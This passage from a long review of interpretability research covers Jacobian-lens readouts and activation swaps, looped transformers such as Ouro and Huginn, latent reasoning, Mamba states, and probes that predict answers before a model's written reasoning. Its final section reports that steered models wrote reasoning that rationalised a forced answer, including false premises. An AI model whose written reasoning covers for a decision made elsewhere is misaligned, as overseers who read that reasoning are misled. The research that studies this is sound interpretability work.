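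The lens finds only a small part of each activation, so the model could be using the rest. To check, the team built a direction for each intermediate without the lens, by averaging activations over prompts that implied it in different ways. They split this direction into its J-space component, which typically held 10 to 15% of its variation, and the remainder. On 90 two-step questions, swapping the J-space component redirected 61% of the answers, compared with 28% for the much larger remainder. Swapping the remainder redirected only 6% when the team also kept the intermediate's J-space content at its normal values. The remainder therefore seems to affect the answer mostly by changing the J-space in later layers.

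These experiments locate an intermediate better by layer than by position in the text, because they applied each swap to every token at once. Other examples show that a model can choose an answer well before the position where it writes that answer. Given the line "The soldier marched into the night", Sonnet 4.5 completed the couplet with "Prepared to face the coming fight". The lens showed "fight" at the start of the second line. When the team swapped it for "light", the line ended with "morning light", so the swap also changed the word before the rhyme. In seven other prompts, a user asked the model to think of an item and not reveal it yet. The item it later named was already at or near the top of the lens while the model was still reading the request. A version of the model that had not yet been trained as an assistant typically showed no such early choice.

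### Tasks that the swap does not affect

The same content can be readable in two tasks but matter in only one. The team gave Sonnet 4.5 a Spanish passage, asked it to do various tasks with it, and replaced "Spanish" with "French" in the J-space at the question's tokens.

| Task | Normal answer | Answer after the swap |
|---|---|---|
| Name the language | Spanish | French |
| Name a famous author in that language | García Márquez | Victor Hugo |
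| Give the word for "hello" | Hola | Bonjour |
| Continue the passage | Fluent Spanish | Fluent Spanish |
| Say whether the passage changes language partway | Yes | Yes |

For the last task, the researchers inserted a French sentence into the passage, and the model still detected it after the swap. Across eight passages, the lens showed the language's name about equally often in every kind of task, so a probe for "Spanish" would have succeeded equally well on all of them, though only some of the answers depended on what the probe read.

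Line length gave a similar result. When Sonnet 4.5 continued a passage with lines of a fixed width, it broke its own lines in about the right place. The lens showed no numbers, and swapping counts in the forties for counts in the sixties did not move the break. When the team asked for the length of a line, numbers appeared in the lens, and the same swap changed the answer from 46 to 65. When they asked only for the first letter of the number, the swap changed the answer from F to S, so the model had used the swapped count in a further step. The model must have had some measure of length in every task, but it used the J-space only when it had to state the length or work something out from it.

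The broadest test removed the ten strongest lens directions at every token, except those for words the model was already likely to say next. When the removal covered the widest range of layers, accuracy on two-step questions fell to nearly zero. Performance on multiple-choice knowledge questions, sentiment classification and finding answers in a passage was almost unaffected. Performance on school mathematics problems fell much less when the model could write out its steps than when it had to answer directly. The team suggests that the written steps hold results the model would otherwise have to keep in the J-space.

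The team suggests that these differences arise because the model needs the J-space when a result has to go to whatever operation the prompt calls for, while well-practised operations have their own routes. In Anthropic's *A global workspace in language models* (2026), a summary for general readers, the main evidence is a swap of "France" for "China" that changed the answers to four different questions, about the country's capital, language, continent and currency. If the model kept a separate copy of the country for each question, the same edit should have changed at most one answer. Results were more mixed in the paper's wider test, which covered countries, months, animals and numbers. The swap produced the intended answer in 76 of 192 trials, and in 101 when the team doubled its strength. It worked in 42 of 48 trials for countries, and in none for numbers at normal strength.

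The team also found a split between flexible and practised tasks partly because it chose tasks where the difference was obvious. It concedes that nobody can yet predict whether a new task will need the J-space.

### When one reading wins

So far the question had one correct intermediate, and the issue was when it appeared. Gurnee and colleagues also tested what happens when the input supports two readings equally well. They took sentences such as "My sister has always wanted to visit" and ended each with a token that was a blend of two countries. If a and b are the initial vectors of the two country names, the model received

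(1 − α)b + αa

with α running from 0, which is purely country B, to 1, which is purely country A. At every layer, they measured where the resulting activation lay on the line between the activations for pure B and pure A. This measurement doesn't use the lens, so it is also a check on where the band begins.

In the early layers, the activation's position on the line followed the blend, so an input that was 40% country A gave an activation roughly 40% of the way along. From about layer 38, the activation lay close to one end or the other and switched abruptly at a threshold value of α. Readable words begin to appear in the J-space at the same depth, even for the most ambiguous blends.

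The team also looked at single trials with the most ambiguous blend, much as Sergent and colleagues did with faint sounds. In early layers, most trials were near the midpoint. About halfway through the model, the trials' J-space components had split into two groups, one near each country, while the rest of the activation was often still between the two. In the middle of the band, the rest had split as well. Dehaene, Naccache and colleagues (2026) had proposed such a test for ignition in the first draft of *External commentary on Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*.

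The experiment shows the model settling on a reading of its input within one pass, without any loop. It can't show that the J-space causes the decision, since the J-space could just be where the decision first shows up. The change is also less sudden than the threshold suggests, because most of the sharpening happens gradually between about layers 21 and 42. Similar boundaries may be common in these networks. The paper cites work by Janiak and colleagues, who blended inputs in other models and found that middle-layer activations stay stable over a range of blends and then change sharply. No real text produces a blended token, since even an ambiguous word like "bank" has a single initial vector.

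### Early and late copies of the same word

A word can stay in the J-space throughout the band, but its effect on the answer changes between the early and late layers. The team wrote sentences that implied something without naming it, such as one about a trip with croissants, the Louvre and a climb up a famous iron tower. They asked the model to name either the country or a country that the sentence was *not* describing. They kept 63 items on which it reliably did both, then removed the implied word's lens direction either early in the band (layers 38 to 54) or late (layers 75 to 92).

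Removing the France direction in late layers made the model less likely to say "France" whichever question it was asked, as expected if those layers prepare the word for output. Removing it in early layers hardly affected the model's ability to name France, but when the model was supposed to avoid France, it said "France" about five times as often as before. Disturbing another country's direction by the same amount had a much smaller effect.

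So the model needs the word early when it has to avoid naming France, perhaps because later layers need the word to suppress it. It can name France without the early copy, presumably because later layers recover the country from other activations or from earlier positions in the text. Someone who ran only the naming test would conclude that the early layers of the band contribute nothing. Whether a stage is necessary therefore depends on the question as well as the answer, even when the word at issue is the same.

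### Carrying a word to a later position

A result computed at one token often has to reach another, and in a transformer only attention can move it. The team ranked all the attention heads in the band by how strongly they pass on lens directions and how little they mix them up. They called the top 1% broadcast heads and found most of them in the first half of the band. They then set the output of these heads to zero at every token. For comparison, they did the same to random sets of heads, equal in number and from the same layers.

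The contents of the J-space changed considerably. At the most affected layers in the middle of the band, 67% of the 25 highest-ranked words stayed in the top 25, compared with 86% when the team disabled random heads. The effect on ordinary text was small. The model's most likely next token changed at 5% of positions, compared with 2% for the random heads.

A test that depended on moving information gave a much clearer result. The team told the model that someone might have planted a thought in its activations and asked it to say what it detected. While the model read this message, they added the lens direction for a word such as "lightning". The word could affect the reply only if something carried it from the message to the point where the model named what it had detected. The model reported the planted word at a rate of 0.54 with all its heads working and 0.09 with the broadcast heads disabled.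 Disabling random heads did not lower the rate.

This is strong evidence that a few heads carry reportable content between positions. The team's other behavioural test of these heads concerned descriptions of experience, so neither test shows that an ordinary two-step answer depends on them. A model that has computed "Italy" at the word "boot" may well need heads like these to carry that result to the end of the question, but it could also compute "Italy" again there.

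### What the lens can miss

Because the lens can show only single tokens, "blackmail" appears as "black" and "photosynthesis" as "phot". Gurnee and colleagues think this limit explains some of the failed swaps. Swaps worked poorly when the original word had been weak in the lens, and number words were the weakest. Either the model calculates with small numbers outside the J-space, or it holds them in the J-space in a form that doesn't match the directions for the number words.

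To cover longer words, the team had Claude write short passages that each led up to a chosen word. They averaged the model's activations just before that word and applied some statistical correction to get the word's direction. Swapping the directions for Tchaikovsky and Beethoven made the model call the composer of *Swan Lake* German, but swapping the directions for the first tokens of their names could not. On 126 multi-step questions, the new directions detected intermediates of all lengths about equally well, while the ordinary lens got sharply worse as the words got longer. The new method sometimes shows the answer prematurely in early layers, so it is less suitable for determining when an intermediate appears.

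A list of words also doesn't show how the words relate to each other. A readout of "spider", "legs" and "eight" doesn't show that eight is the number of legs. Some readouts make no sense to people, and the team can't tell whether these are noise or content that nobody has recognised. They also don't know what makes a concept enter the J-space. Most of the evidence comes from one company's study of its own models, but Neel Nanda, who leads language-model interpretability at Google DeepMind, replicated some of the findings on an open model. His commentary appears in the same collection as Dehaene and Naccache's.

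### How many steps fit

If each step of a question needs layers above those used for the previous step, a long enough chain will use all the layers. The sum above took three steps, and its answer reached the top of the lens only at the end. Holding other content also makes the calculation harder. When Sonnet 4.5 had to work out 3² − 2 silently while copying a sentence, the answer reached the top five words of the lens in 95% of trials. When it also had to keep another concept in mind, such as citrus fruits, the rate fell to 72%.

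The theoretical limit is that the number of layers has to grow with the length of the problem. One example is deciding whether one can travel from one station to another on a railway map with n stations. William Merrill and Ashish Sabharwal proved, as Mozer and colleagues report, that a transformer needs about log n layers for this and that about log n are enough. The proof that fewer layers are not enough rests on a widely believed but unproven assumption about parallel computation. The method is like the doubling shortcut for tracing a curve in the last section. Each doubling of the longest route adds one more round of layers, so 1,000 stations take about ten rounds and a million take about twenty.

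The same result covers the simplest kind of state tracking, in which a system is always in one of a fixed number of states and each new symbol moves it to another. A model with a fixed number of layers will therefore fail beyond some length, however large its layers are. But log n grows so slowly that this limit has little bearing on questions with two or three steps. The result also concerns what some setting of the weights could compute, and training may never find that setting, as Mozer and colleagues point out. The two-layer transformer in Tirosh and colleagues' reshuffling experiment shows that a very shallow model can reach its limit on short problems.

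The shortcut works only if a layer can combine several steps before the starting value is available. For example, "add 3, take away 1, add 5" becomes "add 7" for any starting number. Facts are harder to combine this way. To name the currency of the country shaped like a boot in a single step, a model would have to store each country's currency under its shape as well as its name. Otherwise, it has to identify Italy first.

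Mozer and colleagues are most concerned with situations that keep changing as the text goes on. They write the state after token t as

s(t) = f(s(t−1), x(t))

where x(t) is the new token and f is the rule for updating the state. Imagine a story in which a coin moves between boxes according to rules that depend on where it is now. If the model works out the coin's location after the first sentence in layer 5, it can work out the next location in layer 6 at the earliest, then in layer 7, and so on. Each update moves the current state further up. Long before the model runs out of layers, the lower layers at later tokens are working without knowing where the coin is.

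A transformer can often avoid this by attending to earlier text. If the story explicitly gives the coin's location after each move, the model only has to find the last sentence that does so. It can also track several things separately, so ten moves by ten different people need not form a chain of ten steps. The argument applies fully only when each update depends on the previous one and no shortcut combines them.

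Mozer and colleagues illustrate such failures with a guessing game. A user asked Gemini 3, in its fast mode, to think of a number from 1 to 100 and to answer each guess with only "higher" or "lower". It answered "lower" to 60, "lower" to 41 and "higher" to 70, which no number can satisfy. The model could have avoided this without a hidden number by keeping track of the range that was still possible. Lack of depth probably didn't cause the failure, though, because all three guesses and the model's earlier replies were in the text, and working out a range from two comparisons is a short calculation. In another game, the version of Gemini 3 that writes out its reasoning picked 42, wrote it down and still answered "lower" when the user guessed 42. Because the number was in the model's text, this error can't be explained by the number having moved into layers too deep to use.

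The number of steps a model can complete without written reasoning therefore depends on more than its number of layers. Repeated layers could explain GPT-6 Astra's lead in MBaert's tests, described earlier, because they would give the model more layers in which to use each intermediate result. Training could also explain the lead, if it taught the model to find intermediate results sooner or to combine steps.

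## Which iteration decides in networks that loop internally

In the two looped language models that researchers have examined with the Jacobian lens, later rounds work out the answer again even after an earlier round has yielded the right word. Researchers can find the first round that yields the right word by stopping the model after each round, but this does not show that the answer was settled there.

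### Ouro and Huginn from input to output

Ouro-2.6B runs its 48 layers four times, so each token's vector passes through 192 layers before the output. In training, the output layer made a prediction after every loop, and all four predictions counted towards the training loss. A small gate also learned to estimate, after each loop, whether the model should stop.

Huginn-0125 has eight layers: two entry layers, a core of four that runs as many times as the user chooses, and two exit layers. With 16 rounds, a vector passes through 2 + 4 × 16 + 2 = 68 layers. The core receives the entry layers' output again at every round. The training loss used only the prediction after the exit layers, but the number of rounds varied during training and averaged 32.

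These training methods led to intermediate states that differ in how well they predict the output. When Wang and Reid applied the output layer directly to states inside Huginn's core, at 15 to 25% of positions the top token matched the one the model went on to produce, with little change from round to round. In Ouro, the match rate was 1 to 7% in the middle of a loop but 64 to 71% at the end. Huginn's states probably stay weakly readable because training could require the model to produce output after almost any number of rounds.

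### A lens for an unrolled loop

To use the Jacobian lens on these models, Wang and Reid unrolled them, treating each use of a layer as a separate layer. For example, the tenth layer in Ouro's third loop became layer 106 of 192. They then fitted the lens as in the original method.

Each model needed several lenses because a lens works only over a limited distance. When Huginn was given a prompt asking for the capital of the country famous for sushi, the answer was there almost from the start. The lens aimed at round 4 ranked "Tokyo" first in rounds 2 and 3, lenses aimed at rounds 8 and 12 detected it shortly before those rounds, and the lens aimed at round 16 ranked it first in rounds 14 and 15. Each lens could read only the last round or two before its target, so the round-16 lens alone would have misleadingly suggested that the model found the answer near the end.

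### Ouro rebuilds its answer in every loop

In Ouro, harder questions take more loops. When the model is asked for the capital of the country where the Eiffel Tower stands, its top word is "Paris" at the end of loop 1. When it is asked for the currency of the country shaped like a boot, the lens shows only words such as "footwear" and "shoe" in loop 1, and "Italy" appears in loop 2. For 47 + 38, the model has "eighty" by the end of loop 2, but the full answer doesn't settle in the middle layers until loop 4. On ordinary text, the top word after loop 3 matches the final one for 92% of tokens.

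"Italy" is readable in the middle layers of both loop 2 and loop 3. Wang and Reid tested whether the model carries it over from one loop to the next by using the lens's map to project the loop-2 activations forward into loop 3. The projected vector contained "Italy" at only about a tenth of its real strength in loop 3, no more than it contained unrelated words. Within a single loop, the same kind of map preserved "Italy". Wang and Reid attribute the difference to training, which they say forces each loop to end in a form that the output layer can read. Each loop therefore converts its results into that form, and the next loop has to convert them back. This test alone doesn't prove that loop 3 works out "Italy" afresh, because the information could still pass between loops in a form that an averaged linear map can't capture.

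Better evidence comes from repeating the last section's editing test, in which swapping one concept for another, such as France for China, should change the answer to a question about the original concept. The team made the swap in the middle layers of one loop or of several.

| Loops with the swap | Answers that changed as intended |
|---|---|
| 2, 3 and 4 | 38% |
| 2 only | 21% |
| 3 only | 29% |
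| 4 only | 25% |

The edits to single loops failed for different reasons. When the swap in loop 2 failed, the new answer had typically risen to rank 7 by the end of that loop, but the later loops undid the edit. By the end of loop 4, the new answer had fallen to rank 44 and the original answer was back at the top. When the swap in loop 4 failed, the original answer was already at the top when the loop began, and the new one reached only rank 11. No later loop could have undone this edit, but one loop was too short to displace an answer that the earlier loops had established. Editing all three loops kept the original answer from recovering, and in the successful trials the original answer's median final rank was 294.

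Removing content gave a similar result, but only for small removals. Removing the direction for the concept in question from loop 2 left all 42 previously correct answers correct. Removing the ten lens directions that best described each state instead left only 6 of the 42 correct. Later loops can evidently restore one missing concept from what is left, but can't make up for a broad loss.

This is why being able to read an answer in the first loop doesn't make that loop decisive. On the Eiffel Tower question, "Paris" is decodable after loop 1, and stopping there would produce it. But if later loops also work out the answer, the final output may not depend on the copy in loop 1. Wang and Reid didn't edit loop 1 alone, so this is an inference from what happened in loop 2. On other questions, an early reading would be wrong. When they asked which currency the boot-shaped country used before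 2002, Ouro correctly answered the Italian lira, but "euro" was most prominent in loop 2, where the lens found it 259 times. That count then fell to 188 while the count for "Italy" rose from 177 to 390.

In Ouro, the final answer seems to depend on several loops that mostly agree with one another. Coming last doesn't make the fourth loop decisive; an edit there usually failed.

### Huginn works from its input at every round

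Huginn has no supervised loop ends, and "Tokyo" stays readable from round 2 or 3 to round 16. The experiment described earlier, in which replacing the input always changed the answer, suggests that the core does not simply store the answer and pass it on. The old answer faded within about two rounds of the replacement, and the new one came close to the top within about four.

Wang and Reid also weakened the input instead of replacing it. At three quarters of its normal strength, at least seven of eight prompts still gave the usual next token. At a quarter or less, none did, even when the team weakened the input only for the last four rounds. When they cut it off completely from round 8, the answer's median rank went from 11 in round 7 to 2,749 in round 8 and then to about 40,000, which is chance level. Some of this collapse may be damage, since the core never ran without an input in training.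 Replacing one real input with another avoids that problem, and it too showed that the state holds an answer for only about two rounds, so the core keeps "Tokyo" by repeatedly computing it from the same input.

Edits to Huginn fit this pattern. Swapping a concept near the last round produced the intended answer in 13% of trials, the same rate as swapping it near rounds 8, 12 and 16 together, whereas swapping it near round 12 alone did so in only 3%. Even the higher rate was low, partly because the unedited model got only 44% of these questions right. Removing content gave a clearer contrast. Removing ten directions near the last round eliminated all 28 correct answers, whereas the same removal near round 12 eliminated only one.

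So the final answer depends on Huginn's last few rounds, even though it was readable long before them. On these simple prompts, the first few rounds were enough to produce the answer, and the model would probably have given the same one if it had stopped much earlier.

### Words that Huginn can't report

Huginn was the best of the tested models at reporting a word that replaced one it was already about to say. When the researchers asked for an example of some category and swapped the model's choice for another, the new word reached the top five in 124 of 126 trials. When they instead planted a concept unrelated to what the model was computing and asked it to name that concept, none of the 97 planted words reached the top 100 at any strength, though the median rank improved from 40,666 to 16,258 at the greatest strength.

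Ouro's top choice was the planted word 31% of the time. An ordinary 27-billion-parameter model, Qwen3.6-27B, also failed, so size alone isn't enough. Wang and Reid think the ability comes from training the model to produce output after every loop. That fits the three models, but they also differ in size, data and design, and there is only one model of each kind. Huginn's dependence on its input may also contribute to its failure, since nothing in the input would renew a planted word, but this can't explain why Qwen failed.

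The Ouro results also held in a version with further training on written reasoning. This version again needed edits in every remaining loop, and it named planted words just as often.

### Whether each round makes one step

A looped network might solve an eight-step problem by taking one step per round. Lu and colleagues (2025) looked for such a chain of steps in Huginn and found little evidence of one. They read the core's states with the logit lens and through the exit layers, and the two readings disagreed systematically. Blayney and colleagues (2026) found that the states in the looped models they studied settle into a cycle, and that each round repeats the stages of an ordinary feedforward pass.

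Ordinary text doesn't come with a list of correct intermediate states, so nobody can check whether a given round produced the right one. In *Inside the Loop*, Sesodia, Sock and colleagues (2026) therefore used an artificial task where every step is known. The model reads a shuffled list of links that join 16 numbered points into a ring. It then gets a starting point and a number of hops, and has to name the point where the walk ends. With the links 3→11, 11→6, 6→2 and 2→9, four hops from 3 lead to 9. During training, the model was scored only on its final answer.

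A small model with four layers looped eight times learned the task in all five training runs. An ordinary 32-layer model with eight times as many weights never learned it at the same learning rate, but did in four of five runs at a lower one. Looping therefore made the task easier to learn, though the ordinary model could also represent a solution.

In the ordinary model, no point beyond the start of a four-hop walk was decodable in the first 25 layers, and then all of them became decodable between layers 26 and 30. In the looped model, the points became decodable one after another, and the number of hops per round depended on how many rounds the model had. For eight hops, a model with 16 rounds advanced about one hop per round in two of three runs and had finished by round 12. A model with eight rounds kept roughly the same pace but less regularly, and one with four rounds made several hops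 in each round.

To test whether the models used these points, Sesodia and colleagues copied activations between prompts that had the same ring but different starting points. They copied only the activations at the position where the model writes its answer and left the links unchanged. In two of three runs, copying after round 2 always made the model give the other prompt's answer. In the third run, this happened only from round 6. The later rounds evidently continued along the ring from the point represented in the copied state.

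It may contain more than a position, though. If it contained only a position, the model would have begun the walk on one ring and finished it on the other when the second prompt had a different ring. This happened in only one of five runs. The researchers also caution that pretraining on ordinary text may never produce such a staircase. They suggest that Lu and colleagues may have missed some structure by using lenses without trained probes, or that Huginn never developed it because its number of rounds varied during training.

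Wu, Hu and Zhang (2026), in *Shared Weights, Selected Computations*, found that the pace can vary even within one model. They looped a two-layer block and trained it on eight-hop walks, again scoring only the final answer. The model's output mostly advanced one point per round on some inputs and two on others. A model with only six rounds advanced irregularly because it had to cover eight hops.

Because the weights are the same in every round, the difference has to come from the state that enters the block. Wu and colleagues tested this by freezing the six-round model after training and placing a learned linear map J in front of one extra round:

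h(7) = F(J(h(6)))

Here h(6) is the state after the sixth round and F is the frozen block. Without J, the extra round moved one point past the answer in 48.2% of cases. One version of J raised this to 99.6%, and another made the same block move two points in 98.2% of cases. J changes each token's vector separately and can't look up a link between points, so the block must have done the lookup.

The choice of step depends largely on attention, which determines where a position takes its information from. Wu and colleagues tested this in three models by copying only the attention patterns from a run with J into a run without it. This raised the share of one-point moves from 39.2% to 61.6%, and the reverse swap lowered it from 99.7% to 68.1%. They also lightly fine-tuned Ouro on stories in which people pass a letter along, then trained a map for the model. On questions with eight transfers,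 Ouro got none of 256 right without the map and 251 right with it. Copying the attention patterns of just 16 heads in the fourth loop produced 248 correct answers.

Optimisation can find artificial routes to an answer, so J's success doesn't prove that the model makes the same choice in normal use. But when the researchers trained the block differently, the moves J could produce changed, which suggests that J mostly selects among abilities the block already has. J also worked less well with repetition, with only 56.3% of answers right after three extra rounds with the one-point map.

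### When extra rounds help and when they spoil the answer

Some looped models have to choose for themselves when to stop. After loop t, Ouro's gate gives a probability e(t) of stopping there, provided that the model hasn't stopped already. The overall probability of stopping at that loop is

q(t) = e(t) × (1 − e(1)) × … × (1 − e(t−1))

and the last loop gets whatever is left. On ordinary text, Wang and Reid found average values of 0.03, 0.14, 0.34 and 0.49 for the four loops of Ouro-2.6B. In use, the model stops once the running total passes a threshold. A token with exactly those values and a threshold of 0.5 would stop after loop 3, where the total is 0.51.

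*Adaptive Depth in Looped Transformers* (Popescu, Sáez de Ocáriz Borde and Liò, 2026) compared using the gate with running all four loops in the smaller Ouro-1.4B.

| Test | Average loops with the gate | Correct with the gate | Correct with four loops |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenBookQA | 2.80 | 42.0% | 43.0% |
| ARC-Easy | 2.53 | 82.4% | 84.0% |
| ARC-Challenge | 2.65 | 59.5% | 60.2% |
| CommonsenseQA | 3.23 | 75.1% | 75.6% |

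The loops that the gate skipped would have added between 0.5 and 1.6 percentage points of accuracy. These are net gains, so the later loops may also have changed some correct answers to wrong ones. Simple rules, such as stopping when the model is confident or when its state barely changes, did about as well as the gate. Across twelve combinations of model and test, the best simple rule was more accurate than the gate in five and used fewer loops in seven, though many of the differences were small.

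When a correct answer first appears also depends on training, as it did in the recurrent vision networks. Popescu and colleagues trained small models with up to six loops on arithmetic problems. One model was scored on every loop during training, with more weight on the early loops. It answered every problem correctly after an average of 1.26 loops when it stopped once its confidence was high enough. Another model learned the task together with a gate that set how much each loop counted in training. That model got only 76.1% right even with all six loops. Fitting a new gate to a frozen model of this kind didn't help, so the problem seems to be the states that the loops learned to produce.

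Extra rounds often have no measurable effect in Huginn. The multiple-choice test mentioned earlier was typical. In Liu and colleagues' results, going from 16 to 32 rounds changed the score on each of seven such tests by less than half a point.

Liu and colleagues also found a way to get more out of the loops without adding any. They take the scores z(1) that the model would give each token after the first loop and the scores z(R) after the last, and then exaggerate the difference:

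z′ = z(R) + ω(z(R) − z(1))

The size of ω sets how far to move the scores. On the AIME 2024 mathematics competition, this adjustment raised a reasoning version of Ouro-2.6B from 61.88% to 73.33%. Later loops therefore tend to move the scores in a useful direction, and on these problems the model stops before moving them far enough.

Extra loops can also turn a right answer into a wrong one. In *Retrofitting Recurrent Depth into a Pretrained Language Model*, Shapiro (2026) converted a small ordinary model, Qwen2.5-0.5B, into a looped one by repeating its middle twelve layers. The training problems list who passes to whom, for example Ben to Max, Max to Eve and Eve to Kai, and ask which person one reaches after a given number of passes. Shapiro first scored every loop against the person reached at that pass, and later scored only the final answer. The model still made one pass per loop, so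 extra loops can take it past the right person.

The model also moved past the answer if it kept looping. If the question asks for three passes from Ben, the correct answer, Kai, can be decoded after the third loop, and the model would output it if stopped there. A fourth loop moves on to whoever comes after Kai. Shapiro set the number of loops by hand in these experiments, and an attempt to train a component to choose the number gave a negative result.

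Wu and colleagues' models solved a very similar problem, but unlike Shapiro's model, they stayed at the end of the walk once they reached it, even when the researchers ran them for 16 rounds. The difference probably comes from training. Shapiro's model was first trained on a separate target for each loop, while Wu's models were trained only to have the final answer ready after a fixed number of rounds.

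### Reasoning steps passed on as vectors

COCONUT also loops, but over a longer path, feeding its final vector back in as the next input. CODI, a related method, trains a model to take these latent steps while matching some of the internal states of a model that writes out its reasoning. Li, Bai and colleagues (2026), in *Dynamics Within Latent Chain-of-Thought*, studied both methods in models that take six latent steps before answering.

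Researchers replaced one step's vector with zeros, let the remaining steps run, and counted how often the final answer changed. On school mathematics problems, 10 to 20% of answers or more changed in several of the models. On common-sense questions, the figure mostly stayed below 10%. The effect depended on which step they removed and was often greatest for steps in the middle. Fewer answers changed in larger models.

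On most questions, then, no single latent step was necessary. The steps may still be useful, since later ones could compensate for a zeroed step by using the question again. Some of the changes could also have come from the zeros themselves, which no real step would produce.

Li and colleagues also stopped the models after each step and recorded when a correct answer first appeared. On the common-sense questions, most of the gains came in the first few steps, while on the mathematics problems several models kept improving up to the sixth. Their measure counts a question as solved from the first correct answer on, even if the answer at a later step is wrong. The score therefore can never fall, and it doesn't show when a model's answer became final.

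When the team altered one step of a written solution, the effect was mostly on the next step, but in the latent models it often skipped several steps. In COCONUT it frequently went from an early step straight to the last. The order of latent steps is therefore a poor guide to which of them depend on each other. A model's output could also favour one answer well before its internal states had settled on it.

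### A state carried from token to token

Mamba loops over the text instead of over its layers. At token t, each layer updates a state s and uses it to produce an output y:

s(t) = A s(t−1) + B x(t)
y(t) = C s(t) + D x(t)

where x(t) is the layer's input and the model adjusts some of the other quantities to the current token. The state summarises everything so far, while the residual stream belongs to one token. Wang and Reid (2026), in *Residual Streams Read, Recurrent States Remember*, fitted separate Jacobian lenses to each in several Mamba models.

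Mamba-2 was asked about the northern border of the US state where the Space Needle is located. At the end of the landmark's name, "Seattle", which the prompt never mentions, became readable in both the residual stream and the recurrent state. In the residual stream, it dropped out of the top 100 at every layer while the model processed "its northern border", then returned at the last token. In one layer's recurrent state, it ranked first throughout. This suggests that the recurrent state stores the intermediate result until it is needed, although "Seattle" could have returned to the residual stream in some other way. In another example, the model correctly gave 5 as the number of the month whose birthstone is the emerald, but "May" was readable only in the residual stream.

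Reading a concept in the state was much easier than using it to change an answer. One kind of edit pushed both the state and the residual stream towards a new concept, and in Mamba-2 it put that concept among the top five words in 333 of 335 trials. On two-step questions, the same kind of edit often made the models output the new concept itself instead of the answer that follows from it. For example, on a question about a scientist's first name, replacing Einstein with Newton should change the answer to "Isaac", but a model might just output "Newton". In Mamba-3, pushing the state alone gave the right new answer on 16 of 90 questions, and pushing both the state and the residual stream gave it on none.

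These models are small and got only 20 to 27 of the 90 questions right before any edit, so many of the failures may be on questions they couldn't answer anyway. Still, the near-perfect success at naming the concept shows that the edits reached the output, though they rarely reached the second step of the question in a form the model could use.

### Repeated stages in a network without a loop

A network can also repeat itself without sharing weights. *From Growing to Looping* (Kapl, Angelis et al., 2026) compared looped models with "depth-grown" ones, which start shallow and get deeper during training as the researchers copy layers in the middle. The copies then train separately, so the finished model is an ordinary feedforward transformer in which every layer has its own weights.

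Yet the depth-grown model had much in common with a looped model of the same depth. In both, attention contributed to the residual stream in a pattern that repeated every four layers, the size of the copied or looped block. Both also relied more on their late layers than a standard transformer did. On problems where a variable gets its value through a series of assignments, answers read out from intermediate layers kept improving until late in the pass in both models, but stopped improving sooner in the standard one. When Kapl and colleagues looped a middle block of a depth-grown model that had never looped in training, its accuracy on some simple reasoning tasks rose by up to a factor of two.

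Jacobs and colleagues took trained vision transformers, which are feedforward models that apply the transformer design to images, and recast them as a few blocks that each run several times. Where this works, asking which layer determines the answer amounts to asking which repetition does.

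## Whether the answer is fixed before the written reasoning ends

A language model that writes out its reasoning runs another full pass with every token, so it can do far more computation than a looped model does in its extra rounds. It may not need all of that computation. Several studies from 2026 find that a probe can predict the final answer before the reasoning starts, or that an answer forced long before the reasoning ends matches the final one. The models may be deciding first and reasoning afterwards, but a model that starts with a guess, tests it and usually keeps it would produce many of the same measurements.

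### Predicting the answer before the first word

Cox, Kianersi and Garriga-Alonso (2026), in *Post-Hoc Reasoning in Chain of Thought*, looked for the answer at the last token before the reasoning. They gave four kinds of yes-or-no question to five small models from the Gemma 2 and Qwen 2.5 families. Every prompt ended with "Let's think step by step:", and the team read the activations at the colon. They averaged the activations over training questions where the model went on to answer yes, did the same for no, and took the difference:

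w = μ(yes) − μ(no)

The probe then scores a new question by how closely its activations point along w. On most tasks its AUC (another name for AUROC) was above 0.9. These are the results for the largest Qwen model:

| Question | Correct without reasoning | Correct with reasoning | AUC of the probe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Does the statement contain an anachronism? | 75.2% | 87.0% | 1.000 |
| Does the conclusion follow from the premises? | 78.4% | 88.6% | 0.778 |
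| Is the behaviour acceptable? | 87.0% | 86.4% | 0.998 |
| Is the sentence about sport plausible? | 79.6% | 87.0% | 0.961 |

The probes did worst on logical deduction, with AUCs from 0.69 to 0.88 across the five models. Writing out the reasoning also helped most on this task, which suggests that the models compute many of those answers as they write.

With two answer options, an AUC of 0.9 corresponds to about 82% correct predictions if the scores for the two answers form bell curves of equal width. Guessing would give 50%, so after the correction for chance described earlier, the probe has found the answer on only about 64% of the questions.

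The scores near 1.0 are much stronger, but the first row of the table shows their limit. The model scored 11.8 points higher with reasoning than without, so its direct answer must have differed from its final answer on at least 11.8% of the questions. Yet the probe predicted the final answer almost perfectly, so the activations evidently held information that the model didn't use when it answered directly. The model may have had trouble matching its judgement to the letter A or B, since the team shuffled the options for every question. Random sampling of the answers could also explain part of the difference.

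Cox and colleagues don't think the probe detects a statement like "my answer is A". When they applied the logit lens to the direction for anachronisms, they got general words such as "impossible". A probe can predict the answer by detecting a property of the question that determines it, whether or not the model has already reached that answer.

As a more direct test, the team replaced the reasoning with three dots on questions that the model had answered correctly. In 18 of the 20 combinations of model and task, the answer changed at most 20% of the time. Some of the unchanged answers could still be guesses, because a model that guesses between two options changes its answer only half the time. A rate of 20% could therefore mean that the model had no settled answer on 40% of the questions.

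They also steered the models by adding a multiple of w to the activations. This often flipped the answer, and did so more often than equally large pushes in random directions perpendicular to w. Strong random pushes flipped about half of the answers, as expected from a model reduced to guessing. The reasoning often changed to fit the new answer. In one case, the model wrote that Lionel Messi is a basketball player. In others, it stated true premises and then drew a conclusion that didn't follow.

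But the steering acted on every token after the prompt, including the final answer. Cox and colleagues caution that it may have pushed the model directly towards one answer word instead of changing a decision made before the reasoning. Stopping the steering just before the final answer would distinguish between the two explanations, but they leave that to future work. They also tried one reasoning model, which is trained to reason at length before answering. Probes had some success on that model, but steering rarely changed its answer.

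### Deciding to use a tool

Many models can call tools, such as a weather service, and must decide whether a request needs one. Esakkiraja, Akhiyarov and colleagues (2026), in *Therefore I am. I Think*, studied this decision in two reasoning models, Qwen3-4B and GLM-Z1-9B, on two sets of requests. Just before the first reasoning token, linear probes predicted whether the model would call a tool. Their AUROC was above 0.9 for all four combinations of model and request set, and above 0.95 for three.

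The probes' AUROC fell to its lowest point about 5% of the way through the reasoning, then recovered to nearly 1 by the end. Their predictions before the reasoning matched their predictions at the end more than 80% of the time. If the two options are about equally common, 80% agreement means that the model had already settled about 60% of the cases, after allowing for matches by chance.

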